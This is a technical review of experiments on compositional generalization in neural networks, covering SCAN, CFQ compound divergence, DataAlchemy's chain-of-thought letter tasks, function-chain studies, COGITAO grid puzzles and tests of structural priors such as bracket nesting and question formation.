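A test can also change the format on purpose, as one of Zhao and colleagues' DataAlchemy splits does. In such tests, the training data often don't determine the correct answer. If the test commands included "jump 2x", nothing in the 72 training commands would show that "2x" means "twice". Even with "please jump thrice", nothing in them would show that "please" calls for no action. An English speaker knows both, but a network trained only on these commands could not learn either from them.

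### Matching the atoms and separating the compounds

Each of these splits tests a hand-chosen gap, and there is no common scale for comparing the gaps. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) proposes one, called distribution-based compositionality assessment, and applies it to SCAN and to a new dataset, CFQ. CFQ has 239,357 generated questions, mostly about films and the people and companies that make them. The model translates each question into a database query that would retrieve the answer.

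The atoms are the generator's rules, of which CFQ has 443 and SCAN has 38, and the compounds are combinations of rules within an example. Each atom should be about as frequent in the test set as in the training set, so that no test is hard merely because it uses rare atoms. The frequencies of compounds should differ as much as possible between the two sets.

To measure both, Keysers and colleagues use the Chernoff coefficient,

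C = Σ pᵃ · q¹⁻ᵃ,

where p is the frequency of an item in training, q is its frequency in the test, and the sum runs over all items. The coefficient is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they have no item in common. Divergence is 1 − C. They set a = 0.5 for atoms, which treats training and test alike. For compounds they set a = 0.1, because they consider it more important whether a compound occurs in training at all than whether its frequencies match.

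Suppose the training set contains "walk twice" and "jump thrice" in equal numbers, and the test set contains "walk thrice" and "jump twice" in equal numbers. Each of the four words makes up a quarter of the words in both sets, so the atom coefficient is 4 · √(1/4 · 1/4) = 1 and atom divergence is 0. No pair occurs in both sets, so every term of the compound coefficient is 0 and compound divergence is 1. This is the ideal test under the two principles.

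In real datasets, large compounds contain smaller ones. If "jump twice" almost always occurred inside "jump twice then look", counting both would count nearly the same thing twice. The method therefore gives less weight to a compound that usually appears within one particular larger compound.

A program builds a split by starting with empty training and test sets and adding one example at a time, choosing the example that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. A maximum compound divergence (MCD) split has the highest compound divergence the program can reach while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. Keysers and colleagues made three MCD splits for each dataset and measured several older kinds of split for comparison. In the pattern split below, no test answer has the same form as a training answer once specific names and actions are blanked out.

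| Split | CFQ atoms | CFQ compounds | SCAN atoms | SCAN compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.047 |
| By answer pattern | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.221 |
| By answer length | 0.033 | 0.176 | 0.034 | 0.437 |
| MCD | 0.020 | 0.694 to 0.713 | 0.014 to 0.020 | 0.734 to 0.736 |

The pattern split sounds strict, but on CFQ its compound divergence is almost the same as that of a random split.

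Keysers and colleagues trained three architectures from scratch, a recurrent network and two kinds of Transformer. On CFQ, accuracy was 97 to 99 percent on a random split but averaged 15 to 19 percent on the MCD splits. On SCAN, it fell from almost 100 percent to between 1 and 6 percent. They then made splits with intermediate compound divergence. Accuracy fell as divergence rose, although on SCAN it stayed near 100 percent up to a divergence of about 0.2. On CFQ, compound divergence accounted for 81 to 88 percent of the variation in accuracy between splits, while the difference in length between training and test examples accounted for 11 to 22 percent.

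This is strong evidence that compound divergence captures something that was hard for these networks, but it does not predict accuracy precisely. The networks scored 29 to 37 percent on one of the CFQ MCD splits, about twice their average over all three, even though the three differ by less than 0.02 in compound divergence. The splits also do not fully control for length, since the average training answer is 73 to 84 percent as long as the average test answer.

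Kim and Linzen object that an MCD split may not correspond to any principled linguistic difference. In COGS, every held-out combination is named and never appears in training, so a failure points to a specific gap. An MCD split mixes many gaps, so it is better than COGS for comparing models on composition in general but worse for finding which combination a model can't handle.

### Why total variation distance ranks splits differently

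Now suppose that all four pairs occur in both training and test, but with different frequencies.

| | walk twice | walk thrice | jump twice | jump thrice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Test | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The words are again equally frequent in both sets, so atom divergence is 0. The compound coefficient is

2 · (0.4^0.1 · 0.1^0.9) + 2 · (0.1^0.1 · 0.4^0.9) ≈ 0.93,

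which gives a compound divergence of about 0.07. Total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences, is ½ · (4 · 0.3) = 0.6. By one measure the sets are almost identical, and by the other they are far apart.

The exponent of 0.1 explains the disagreement. It turns a training frequency of 0.4 into 0.91, 0.1 into 0.79, and 0.001 into 0.50, but leaves 0 unchanged. A pair that is rare in training therefore counts almost as much as a common one, and only an absent pair contributes nothing. Total variation distance instead measures how much probability has moved, regardless of whether any pair has disappeared.

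The two measures can rank splits in opposite orders. Suppose the test set contains all four pairs equally often, while the training set contains three equally often and omits "jump twice". Total variation distance drops from 0.6 to 0.25, but compound divergence rises from 0.07 to 0.23. Atom divergence is 0.014, still within the limit for an MCD split. Compound divergence gives the more sensible ranking for a test of composition, because only this split requires the model to handle an unseen pair.

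Total variation distance has a further problem with support shifts, since it is 1 for any two sets of commands that don't overlap. A random split of the 90 commands therefore gets the same distance as the much harder "jump twice" split.

Total variation distance can't grade support shifts when it treats whole commands as indivisible, but counting the parts of each command solves this. If the nine phrases are the compounds, the "jump twice" split has a compound divergence of about 0.51, while a random split would usually be close to 0. Total variation distance would also distinguish the two splits if it compared phrase frequencies, since it would be 0.54 for the "jump twice" split.

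By the same calculation, with words as the atoms, the running example has an atom divergence of about 0.07, more than three times the limit for an MCD split. "Jump" makes up 25 percent of the verbs in the 72 training commands but 66 percent in the 18 test commands, so a low score could partly reflect too little practice with "jump" in general. The experimenter could correct this by repeating the training commands that contain "jump".

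### Seven million arithmetic programs

Voigt and colleagues measure distance by giving each of their roughly 7 million arithmetic programs a position in two spaces, which requires no list of compounds. The model's task is again to write a program that fits 1,000 input-output pairs.

A program's position in the semantic space depends on what it computes. The program is run on a fixed set of inputs, and the mean of the outputs is subtracted and the result divided by their standard deviation, so that only the shape of the curve matters. The standardized outputs are then compressed to 32 numbers. The position in the syntactic space depends on how the program is written. Its tree of operations is broken into small overlapping pieces, and each kind of piece is counted. The counts are compressed to a vector of 32 numbers, which is scaled to length 1. In both spaces, the distance between two programs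 is the straight-line distance between their positions.

They first tested density shifts. Programs cluster in parts of each space, so ordinary sampling yields few unusual ones. Inverse-density sampling corrects this by selecting each program with probability proportional to its average distance from its five nearest neighbors. For example, a program whose neighbors are 0.2 away on average is four times as likely to be chosen as one whose neighbors are 0.05 away. They used this method to make one dataset spread evenly over the semantic space and another over the syntactic space. A third dataset, called Diverse, is spread evenly over distinct functions.

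They trained a Transformer on 1 million programs from each dataset and tested it on 1,000 held-out programs from each. The table gives pass@1, the probability that a single program written by the model is correct on all 1,000 inputs.

| Training data | Diverse test | Semantic test | Syntactic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |
| Semantic | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Syntactic | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |

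The model trained on Diverse data scored about 19 percent on all three tests, while the model trained on Semantic data scored about 10 percent on the two tests outside its own distribution. Voigt and colleagues cite this contrast as evidence for diverse training data, but it is the most favorable comparison available, since the model trained on Syntactic data scored 13 to 16 percent outside its own distribution. The Semantic model also did far better than the others on its own test, so the Diverse model was more consistent but had a lower peak score. Averaged over the three tests, the Diverse model led the Semantic one by only about 2 percentage points.

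They then tested support shifts. In each space they found the center and chose a radius around it that contained 80 percent of the programs. They trained models only on programs inside the radius, then tested them on other programs inside it and on programs outside it.

In the semantic space, pass@1 was 13.1 percent both inside and outside. In the syntactic space, it fell from 18.8 percent inside to 13.0 percent outside, a drop of 5.8 percentage points, which the paper reports in relative terms as over 30 percent. Allowing ten attempts per problem raised the scores to 41.6 percent inside and 30.5 percent outside, so the gap remained. Voigt and colleagues conclude that Transformers can produce unfamiliar behavior from familiar structures but struggle to produce unfamiliar structures.

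The drop could understate how difficult new structures are for the model, because a model gets credit for any program with the right outputs. Many functions in the dataset can be written in several ways, so when the target program has an unfamiliar structure, the model may succeed by writing a familiar equivalent.

A stricter version of the experiment gives some support for this. Voigt and colleagues kept only the shortest program for each function, and the syntactic drop grew to about 56 percent. But pass@1 was only 0.4 percent inside the radius and 0.2 percent outside. With ten attempts, the scores were 3.7 and 1.6 percent, which is somewhat firmer evidence of the same drop. The training set was also ten times smaller, so the low scores may not be due only to removing equivalent programs.

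Larger models did better in every test, but the gains were log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in computing power added about the same number of percentage points. The syntactic gap did not close as the models grew, and Voigt and colleagues see this as a fundamental bottleneck of the architecture. However, their models had only two to eight layers and answered without a chain of thought, so the trend may not hold for much larger models or for models that reason in steps.

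### How the embedding decides what counts as far

An embedding maps programs to positions. Voigt and colleagues use two embeddings, one based on syntax and the other on behavior, and these often differ in which programs they place close together. For example, x + x and x · x are close in syntax because they differ by one operator. But their graphs are a straight line and a parabola, and their outputs are uncorrelated over inputs from −10 to 10, so they are far apart in behavior. Voigt and colleagues found many such pairs in a sample of shorter programs.

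The semantic embedding also ignores differences that matter for the task. The programs x and x + x have the same position because standardizing the outputs removes the factor of 2, yet an answer of x is wrong when the target is x + x. Adding sin(x) to exp(x) barely changes the shape of the curve, because exp(x) reaches about 22,000 at x = 10, but a model that has to find exp(x) + sin(x) must still detect the sine.

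This leaves two explanations for the equal scores inside and outside the semantic radius. The models may have generalized to new behavior, or semantic distance may not track what makes a program hard to find. Voigt and colleagues favor the first. But they also report that in the density experiment, the programs that models solved outside their training distribution were on average closer to the training data in both spaces than the ones they failed. This suggests that semantic distance matters in some cases, and that distance from the center is a poor substitute for distance from the nearest training example.

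Compound divergence similarly depends on which combinations researchers choose to count as compounds. Keysers and colleagues can defend their choice because the resulting divergence correlates strongly with accuracy, but they showed this only for the networks they tested. Furrer and colleagues raised the average score on the CFQ MCD splits from 18.9 to 42.1 percent by combining a large pretrained model with a query format closer to the wording of the questions. They also cite a modular network with a separate memory that solved SCAN's MCD splits perfectly, while standard architectures scored between 1 and 6 percent at the same compound divergence.

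## Models trained from scratch and tested on new combinations

A network that fails on new combinations may have learned nothing general about the parts, or it may have learned the parts but seen too little evidence that they combine freely. Zhao and colleagues favor the first explanation. They trained models on problems from their generator, DataAlchemy, with a written chain of thought for every problem, and concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" that fails outside the training distribution. In other experiments on similar tasks, models succeeded on new combinations, and the main difference seems to be how many combinations the models saw in training.

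### Rotating and shifting letters

DataAlchemy's atoms are the 26 letters, and its main task is to apply two operations in a row to a short string. Rotation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A. The cyclic shift moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL and the instruction "rotate, shift", the model should write the intermediate string NCCY and then the answer CCYN. The output is an exact match only if both strings are right.

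Zhao and colleagues trained models of many sizes in two common Transformer designs. When the test used the same pair of operations as the training data, exact match was 100 percent. Two operations make four ordered pairs, and when models were trained on three and tested on the fourth, exact match fell to 0.01 percent. It was 0 percent on two harder tests, in which one or both of the test operations were missing from training.

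Separate scores for the intermediate step and the final answer show two kinds of failure.

| Pairs in training | Pair in test | Step right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| shift–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

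Zhao and colleagues trace the 0.01 percent score to coincidental matches on strings like ANAN, which becomes NANA whether a model rotates or shifts it. Of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, 26 have this property, or about 0.006 percent, which rounds to 0.01. A model would therefore get this score if it did the first step correctly and then always applied the wrong operation.

### What the training data left open

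In the last two rows of the table, the models get every answer right after writing the wrong intermediate string. Rotation and shifting commute, like the two letter functions that turned ABCD into CDEB, so their order doesn't affect the result. A model trained only on rotate–shift can ignore the instruction, always rotate first and still get the right answer. Zhao and colleagues call this unfaithful reasoning, and the written step indeed doesn't follow the instruction. But every training example had the same instruction, so reading it could not have improved the model's predictions during training.

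They repeated the test with an operation that reverses the string, because reversing and shifting don't commute. Models trained on shift–reverse and tested on reverse–shift got every step and every answer wrong. This confirms that the earlier correct answers depended on the operations commuting. These models also saw only one instruction in training, so the result doesn't show that a model can't learn to follow instructions. When models were trained on three of the four pairs and tested on the remaining one, exact match was 7 percent for shift–shift and 9 percent for reverse–reverse.

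The rotate–rotate test is an odd choice because shifting each letter 13 places through the alphabet twice restores the original string. A model could get every final answer right by copying the input, so only the intermediate string shows whether it can rotate. Reversing a string twice has the same flaw.

The scores of 0 on the harder tests are not very informative, because no learner could know what "shift" means if training never includes it. The same objection applies when training strings use only the letters A to M and test strings use only N to Z, at least for rotation, because the model never sees what rotation does to N. However, models also scored 0 when the test strings rearranged familiar letters, and missing information is a less convincing explanation for that result.

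In one failure that Zhao and colleagues describe, a model trained on rotate–shift had to rotate HUSP twice. It rotated once, giving UHFC, and then shifted, giving HFCU. Rotation had appeared in its training data only as a first step, and "rotate, then shift" fit every training example.

The test with three pairs in training is fair by the standard of the "jump twice" example, since each operation appears both first and second. But if shift–shift is missing, a rotation follows every initial shift in training, so a model can learn to predict the rotation from the shift without using the rest of the instruction. The scores are good evidence that these models learned such a shortcut from three combinations, but much weaker evidence about what models learn from hundreds.

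Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on a small amount of data from the missing pair. The models recovered quickly with a fraction of about 0.00015, or about 69 examples if this is a share of the four-letter strings. They describe fine-tuning as a patch that slightly enlarges the training distribution. But 69 examples don't contain the answers for the other 456,907 strings, and a network with random weights would probably learn little from so few. The models were probably reusing operations they already knew, much as Lake and Baroni's network improved after training on a few commands that combined "jump" with other words.

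Changes in length had a similar effect. Models trained on four-letter strings got no exact matches on strings of two, three, five or six letters, and often wrote four letters anyway. Filling the unused space after each string with blanks didn't help, but packing several examples together and cutting the result into segments did, because training then included text of varying effective length.

The number of steps mattered too. When a model trained only to rotate twice had to rotate AABD once, it wrote a long, confused intermediate string and ended with AABD, the correct answer for two rotations. When Zhao and colleagues mixed problems with different numbers of steps, a larger share of one-step problems improved one-step accuracy and reduced two-step accuracy.

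In the format tests, they inserted, deleted or replaced between 5 and 30 percent of the tokens. Accuracy fell steadily as noise increased, and insertions did the most damage. As with "please jump thrice", nothing in training shows that a model should ignore the noise token. Deleting a token can also change the question. In one example, the deletion removed one of two operations, so a model trained on two-step problems was given a one-step problem.

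### Larger models, same letters

To check whether their results held only for small models, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two released models, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and Qwen3 with 14 billion. Both reached 100 percent accuracy in-distribution. On a new composition of familiar operations, Llama scored 8.5 percent and Qwen 0.01 percent, and both scored 0 on the harder tests. After training on two-step problems, both scored 0 on one-step and three-step problems, except for Qwen's 0.26 percent at three steps. With 5 percent noise, Llama scored 32 percent and Qwen 10 percent.

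These scores show that size and ordinary pretraining don't prevent the failure, but they are weaker evidence of how the models reason in normal use. Fine-tuning used about 3 million examples (24,000 steps of 128 examples each) from a very narrow set of problems. After that much training on one format, a model may follow the fine-tuning pattern even on a problem it could have solved before fine-tuning if given a plain description of the operations. Describing rotation and shifting in words to the unmodified models would test this possibility.

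### The risk bound

Zhao and colleagues also support their conclusion with a bound on a model's expected loss on test data, where loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2B · TV + B · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

B is the largest possible loss, TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, and n is the number of training examples. The training loss is the average loss over those examples.

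The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent random values is likely to be from its expected value. The proof applies it as if the model were fixed before the training examples were drawn. But training chooses the weights to fit those examples, so the model's losses on them are not a random sample of its losses.

For example, a model could memorize 1,000 randomly drawn four-letter strings and get every other string wrong. If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, its training loss is 0. If the test strings come from the same distribution, TV is also 0, and with δ = 0.05 the upper bound on the test loss is 0.039, but the actual test loss is about 0.998.

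A valid bound has to cover every model that training could have produced. If there are M candidates, a standard correction replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(M/δ). DataAlchemy's smallest model has 62,000 weights. At 16 bits per weight, there are 2^992,000 candidates, and even with 456,976 training examples the last term comes to about 0.87B. More refined methods can give a smaller term than this crude count, but the published proof includes no correction.

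Even a corrected version of the bound would be uninformative for new combinations. None of the test queries can occur in training, so TV is 1 and the middle term is 2B. The loss can never exceed B, so the inequality holds for every possible model. A tighter proof would replace 2B with B, but the inequality would still hold for every model. Since the bound is only an upper limit, a high value doesn't predict failure.

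According to another theorem in the paper, the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of new letters, operations and combinations in a problem. The proof assumes that each new element multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor below 1, which amounts to assuming the exponential decline. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their formula for the effect of length is also a modeling choice. The case for the mirage therefore depends on the experiments.

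### Fifty chains instead of three pairs

Some press coverage, including The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, presented the DataAlchemy paper as a finding about language models in general. Sean Goedecke doubts on his website that a toy example can support broad conclusions about reasoning models, partly because he thinks reasoning probably requires language. Zhao and colleagues concede in their paper that letter strings may not capture the richness and ambiguity of natural language, and point to the Llama and Qwen results as evidence that the findings extend further. But those experiments tested different models on the same kind of letter strings, so they don't answer the objection about language.

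Still, the lack of language can't fully explain the failures, because other models have learned to compose operations on meaningless symbols. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers on chains of five functions. Each input is a string of six symbols drawn from a set of ten, and each function relabels the symbols, for example by turning every 3 into a 7. Every position in the chain has four functions of its own and can also leave the string unchanged, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible chains. The model writes out the string after each step.

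Each training set had 100,000 examples, regardless of how many different chains it contained. The table gives accuracy over all 3,125 chains. In the first three rows, the training data include 21 basic chains, each with at most one function that changes its input.

| Chains in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 21 basic | 14% |
| 21 basic + 5 random | 76% |
| 21 basic + 10 random | 93% |
| 25 random | 75% |
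| 50 random | 98% |
| 100 random | 100% |

Models trained only on single functions scored close to the 10 percent expected from guessing. Including ten chains of combined functions in the training data raised accuracy to 93 percent. Because the amount of data stayed the same, this is direct evidence that the variety of combinations in training causes success on new ones.

Ramesh and colleagues score each symbol in the final string separately, which is more lenient than DataAlchemy's exact match. If errors were independent, 93 percent of symbols correct would mean about 65 percent of strings fully correct. This doesn't affect the main contrast, because when 100 percent of symbols are correct, practically every string is too.

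Nearly all of the 3,125 chains were absent from training. The total variation distance is 1 both for those chains and for DataAlchemy's missing pair, yet accuracy is close to 100 percent on the chains and 0 on the missing pair. Total variation distance therefore doesn't determine whether a chain of thought works.

The written steps were essential. When Ramesh and colleagues trained models to give the final string directly, accuracy was much lower and rose only with the number of chains in training. These scores seem to reflect memorization and guessing rather than partial success on new combinations. A model that learned 2,000 training chains perfectly and guessed on all the others would get 64 percent of all chains right from memory and another 4 percent by guessing.

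| Chains in training | Memory plus guessing | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 9% |
| 500 | 24% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 38% |
| 2,000 | 68% | 66% |

The observed scores never exceed this estimate, so there is no sign that the direct-answer models composed anything new.

Ramesh and colleagues attribute the difference to how many times the network runs. A model that writes its steps can apply one function per run and then read its own output. A model that answers directly has to apply all five functions in a single run, so each function has to be available in a later layer than the function before it in the chain. If the order can vary, the network may need copies of the same function in several layers. The researchers found that in a single-layer model, attention, which picks out relevant earlier tokens, selects the next function and the current string. The feed-forward part then applies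 the function.

Direct answers did work for one kind of chain, in which the first function was one of 25 relabelings and the second was one of 25 reorderings, such as moving a symbol to a different position. After training on 250 of the 625 pairs, the model reached 99 percent accuracy on all 625, compared with the 46 percent it would get by memorizing the training pairs and guessing on the rest. Ramesh and colleagues suspect this was easier because relabeling acts on symbols and reordering acts on positions. DataAlchemy's rotation is a relabeling and its shift is a reordering. Transformers can therefore learn to combine operations of these kinds without written steps if they see enough different pairs.

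Transformers can generalize to thousands of new chains but still depend on a regularity that the experimenter didn't intend them to learn. In the five-step chains, each function normally appears in only one position. A model trained on 100 random chains scored 100 percent when all five functions were in their usual positions, but 11 percent or less when any of them moved. Training on 21 basic chains, 10 normal ones and 100 with functions in unusual positions raised accuracy to 48 percent on chains where all five functions had moved. The same model scored 74 percent on normal chains, down from 88 percent when trained without the 100 unusual ones.

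This supports Zhao and colleagues' claims that reasoning in steps depends on the training distribution and that a model can go wrong after what looks like a minor change. But a model that learns 100 chains and then handles about 3,000 others is doing more than reproducing chains from training, so "mirage" seems too strong. The two experiments also differ in operations, string lengths and scoring. A direct comparison would add many more operations to DataAlchemy and vary only the number of pairs in training.

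### More examples of the same combinations

A larger generator doesn't necessarily provide more varied training data. *COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator of grid puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. A model receives a grid of colored objects and has to output the grid that results from a sequence of transformations, such as moving each object up by one cell or rotating it. The 28 available transformations can form about 17 million sequences of five.

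The composition experiments use only three transformations at a time. In one experiment, the model trains on moving up, rotating and mirroring, separately and in pairs, except the pairs that combine moving up with rotating. Three transformations make at most nine ordered pairs, so the model trains on at most 11 different tasks, including the single transformations. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues trained four kinds of network, each with about 1 million weights, on 100,000 examples.

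Averaged over five such experiments, the networks drew 17 to 81 percent of the in-distribution grids perfectly. On the held-out pairs, the best network got 0.1 percent right and the others got none. Leaving out the single transformations made no real difference. When the networks were trained on single transformations and pairs and tested on sequences of three, they scored 4 to 8 percent.

All four networks could learn individual transformations, so these were not the obstacle. In separate tests on one transformation from each of ten families, the networks reached 80 to 100 percent accuracy after 100,000 examples. They also did fairly well when some things other than the transformation changed. After training on grids with one or two objects, they got 79 to 90 percent of grids with three or four right.

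To find out whether the networks needed more data, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues increased one network's training set to 1 million examples. Accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed at 0, and they conclude that the architecture cannot generalize compositionally. But the extra examples showed the same few combinations on new grids, so the experiment did not increase the variety of combinations, which mattered in Ramesh's experiment. Training on hundreds of different pairs, which the generator could supply, would test the conclusion much better.

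The networks also had to produce the final grid without writing out the intermediate ones, as in the direct format in which Ramesh's models failed even after 2,000 chains. COGITAO can record every intermediate grid, but the reported experiments don't use this feature, so the near-zero scores are not evidence about models that reason in written steps.

The network partly succeeded on an easier version in which every transformation was a one-cell move, getting 30 to 51 percent of the held-out pairs right. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues rule out the possibility that it did so by using an equivalent pair from training, such as left then up in place of up then left. They measure what they call stubbornness, the share of test outputs that match the result of some training sequence, and it was 0 for the one-cell moves. In the harder experiment it ranged from 0 to 73 percent across four training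 runs, so a network sometimes applied a familiar sequence instead of the instructed one, but that doesn't account for all its errors.

Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues also gave the puzzles to released models, with five worked examples in each prompt. With the transformations named in plain words, Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved 39 of 50 puzzles when the examples included single transformations and the requested sequence, and 14 of 50 when the requested combination was new. OpenAI's o3 solved 19 and 4, respectively. Both gaps are large, but an example of the exact sequence also helps a model understand what a transformation's name means. Gemini solved more puzzles with new sequences of three transformations (24 of 50) than with new pairs, so the number of steps alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

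### Looking for composition inside the model

The cause of a model's failure on new combinations may be easier to find in its internal vectors than in its test scores. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) proposes a measure called homomorphism error. A homomorphism is a map that preserves an operation. For example, doubling preserves addition, because doubling 2 + 3 gives the same number as adding the doubles of 2 and 3.

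Here the map takes a phrase to the vector h that represents it in some layer of the model, and the operation combines two phrases. A small function g, fitted after training, tries to predict the vector of the whole from the vectors of the parts. The error is the average squared distance between the two,

HE = average of ‖h(whole) − g(h(part 1), h(part 2))‖².

A low value is supposed to mean that the model builds its representation of "jump twice" systematically from the phrase's parts. For each modifier, such as "twice", the measure fits a separate function g that takes only the vector of the phrase being modified.

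An and Du trained small Transformers on commands like those in SCAN and tested them on commands with 5 to 12 verbs. In the main experiment, they trained the models on commands with up to two verbs and inserted between 0 and 15 meaningless tokens into the training data. As this noise increased, accuracy on the longer commands fell from about 47 to 42 percent, and the modifier error rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. A curve fitted to the error accounted for 73 percent of the variation in average accuracy between noise levels (R² = 0.73).

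That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the curve fits at most 16 averages that span about 5 percentage points. Changing the amount of noise also changes both quantities, so the number of noise tokens might predict accuracy just as well, without examining the model's internals. A stronger test would compare models trained with the same amount of noise and check whether those with lower error generalize better.

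The way An and Du define the vector for a whole phrase is a more serious problem. They compute the vector for "jump twice" as the average of the vectors for "jump" and "twice". If g receives both vectors, it can reach zero error by averaging them, whatever the model has learned about repetition. If g receives only the vector for "jump", the error depends on how well that vector predicts the one for "twice". Random tokens nearby could make the vector for "twice" harder to predict, which would raise the error even if the model composed phrases in the same way.

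An and Du also added the modifier error to the training objective. Across five random seeds, the error fell and accuracy on longer commands rose (p = 0.023 for the accuracy gain). The change in training may well have helped, but the gain doesn't show that better composition was the reason. In this version g receives both vectors, and the squared error also falls if the model's vectors shrink.

Their experiment on training coverage fits better with the results on chains of functions. Models trained only on single-verb commands scored 35 to 47 percent on the longer commands, compared with 40 to 60 percent when training included commands with two or more verbs. Single-verb commands never contain "then", so the models trained only on them had no examples of how to join two phrases. Raising the maximum from two verbs to four, or the number of layers from one to ten, brought little further improvement.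 An and Du cite *Systematic generalization in language models scales with information entropy* (2025) for the finding that success on new combinations depends on how the parts are distributed in the training data.

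## Training data that fit two rules, and tests that tell them apart

An experimenter can generate training examples that all fit two rules, then test the model only on cases where the rules disagree. This test is a poor measure of ability because the training data don't determine which rule is right. But it can show which structure the model assumes by default (its structural prior), and a score of 0 percent is as informative as a score of 100 percent.

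### Counting brackets or nesting them

Suppose a model reads strings of six round brackets and answers yes or no. Under the counting rule, the answer is yes if the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. The 64 possible strings fall into three groups.

| Example | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Strings | Use |
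|---|---|---|---|---|
| (())() | yes | yes | 5 | training |
| (((()) | no | no | 44 | training |
|)(() | yes | no | 15 | test |

A model can get all 49 training strings right either by counting or by checking nesting. On the 15 test strings, a model that counts always answers yes, and a model that checks nesting always answers no. If the nesting rule defines the correct answers, the counting model scores 0 percent and the nesting model scores 100 percent.

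In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues ran this test with strings of up to 40 brackets. They trained 270 small Transformers that differed in depth, random seed and other settings, and all reached at least 99 percent accuracy in-distribution. On strings where the two rules give different answers, one group of models scored near 0 percent and another scored high.

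A small third group of models answered yes whenever the string began with an opening bracket. In the six-bracket version, this shortcut would score 67 percent because 10 of the 15 test strings begin with a closing bracket, so a middling score doesn't necessarily mean a model mixes the two intended rules. The shortcut gets half of the negative training examples wrong, so these models can't have relied on it in-distribution. Li and colleagues suspect that it is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar kinds of strings.

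### The first auxiliary verb or the main one

The best-known version of the design uses English questions. To turn "The zebra does chuckle" into "Does the zebra chuckle?", a learner could move either the first auxiliary verb in the sentence or the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules produce different questions only when another auxiliary comes before the main clause's auxiliary.

- Statement: Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle.
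- Moving the main auxiliary: Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?
- Moving the first auxiliary: Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear examples like this but all learn the main-auxiliary rule, so humans must have an innate bias toward rules based on sentence structure. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) looked for such a bias in neural networks. They used a grammar with 75 words to train networks both to copy statements and to turn them into questions. Statements with a clause attached to the subject, like the one about the zebras, appeared in training only as sentences to copy.

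Most networks garbled the test questions, so McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word, which shows which auxiliary a network moved. They trained 100 copies of each type of recurrent network. The types differed in how they updated their memory after each word and in whether they used attention to look back at the input. Where attention was used, it selected parts of the input by either position or content. The table gives the median share of test questions that began with the main auxiliary.

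| Memory unit | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | failed in-distribution | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

GRUs and LSTMs usually perform about equally well in applications, but here they differ sharply in which rule they follow. Part of the reason seems to be that a GRU keeps its memory values between −1 and 1, while some of an LSTM's values can grow without limit. Unbounded values make it easier to count words, and counting helps a network track which auxiliary came first. When McCoy and colleagues bounded the values in the LSTM with attention by position, its share rose from 5 to 43 percent. Removing the bounds from the matching GRU lowered its share from 78 to 54 percent.

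A preference for the main auxiliary doesn't prove that a network has a general bias toward sentence structure. In a second task, the networks had to change "my zebra by the yaks swam" to the present tense. The verb becomes "swims" if it agrees with the subject, "zebra", and "swim" if it agrees with the nearest noun, "yaks". Every network that read words in sequence overwhelmingly made the verb agree with the nearest noun, including the networks that had preferred the main auxiliary.

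Only a network built around each sentence's correct syntax tree followed the structure in both tasks, scoring 99 percent on questions and 94 percent on verbs. With incorrect trees, it scored 5 and 7 percent. McCoy and colleagues concluded that humanlike generalization may require built-in syntactic structure, at least for learning from text alone. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) weakens this conclusion. It reports that some networks with a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, clearly favor the main auxiliary after training on sentences without trees.

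These preferences are defaults and don't limit what a network can learn. When McCoy and colleagues added training questions that showed which auxiliary to move, the tree network and an ordinary GRU both learned whichever rule the data supported, with 100 percent accuracy on the first word.

### What changes a Transformer's preference

Early studies found that Transformers trained from scratch also moved the first auxiliary. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, attribute this partly to ending training too soon. Researchers often stop when in-distribution accuracy stops improving. At that point, the Transformers in this study moved the main auxiliary in fewer than 40 percent of test questions on average, but with much longer training the average rose to somewhat under 90 percent. Models with an intermediate number of layers switched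 to moving the main auxiliary more often than very shallow or very deep ones.

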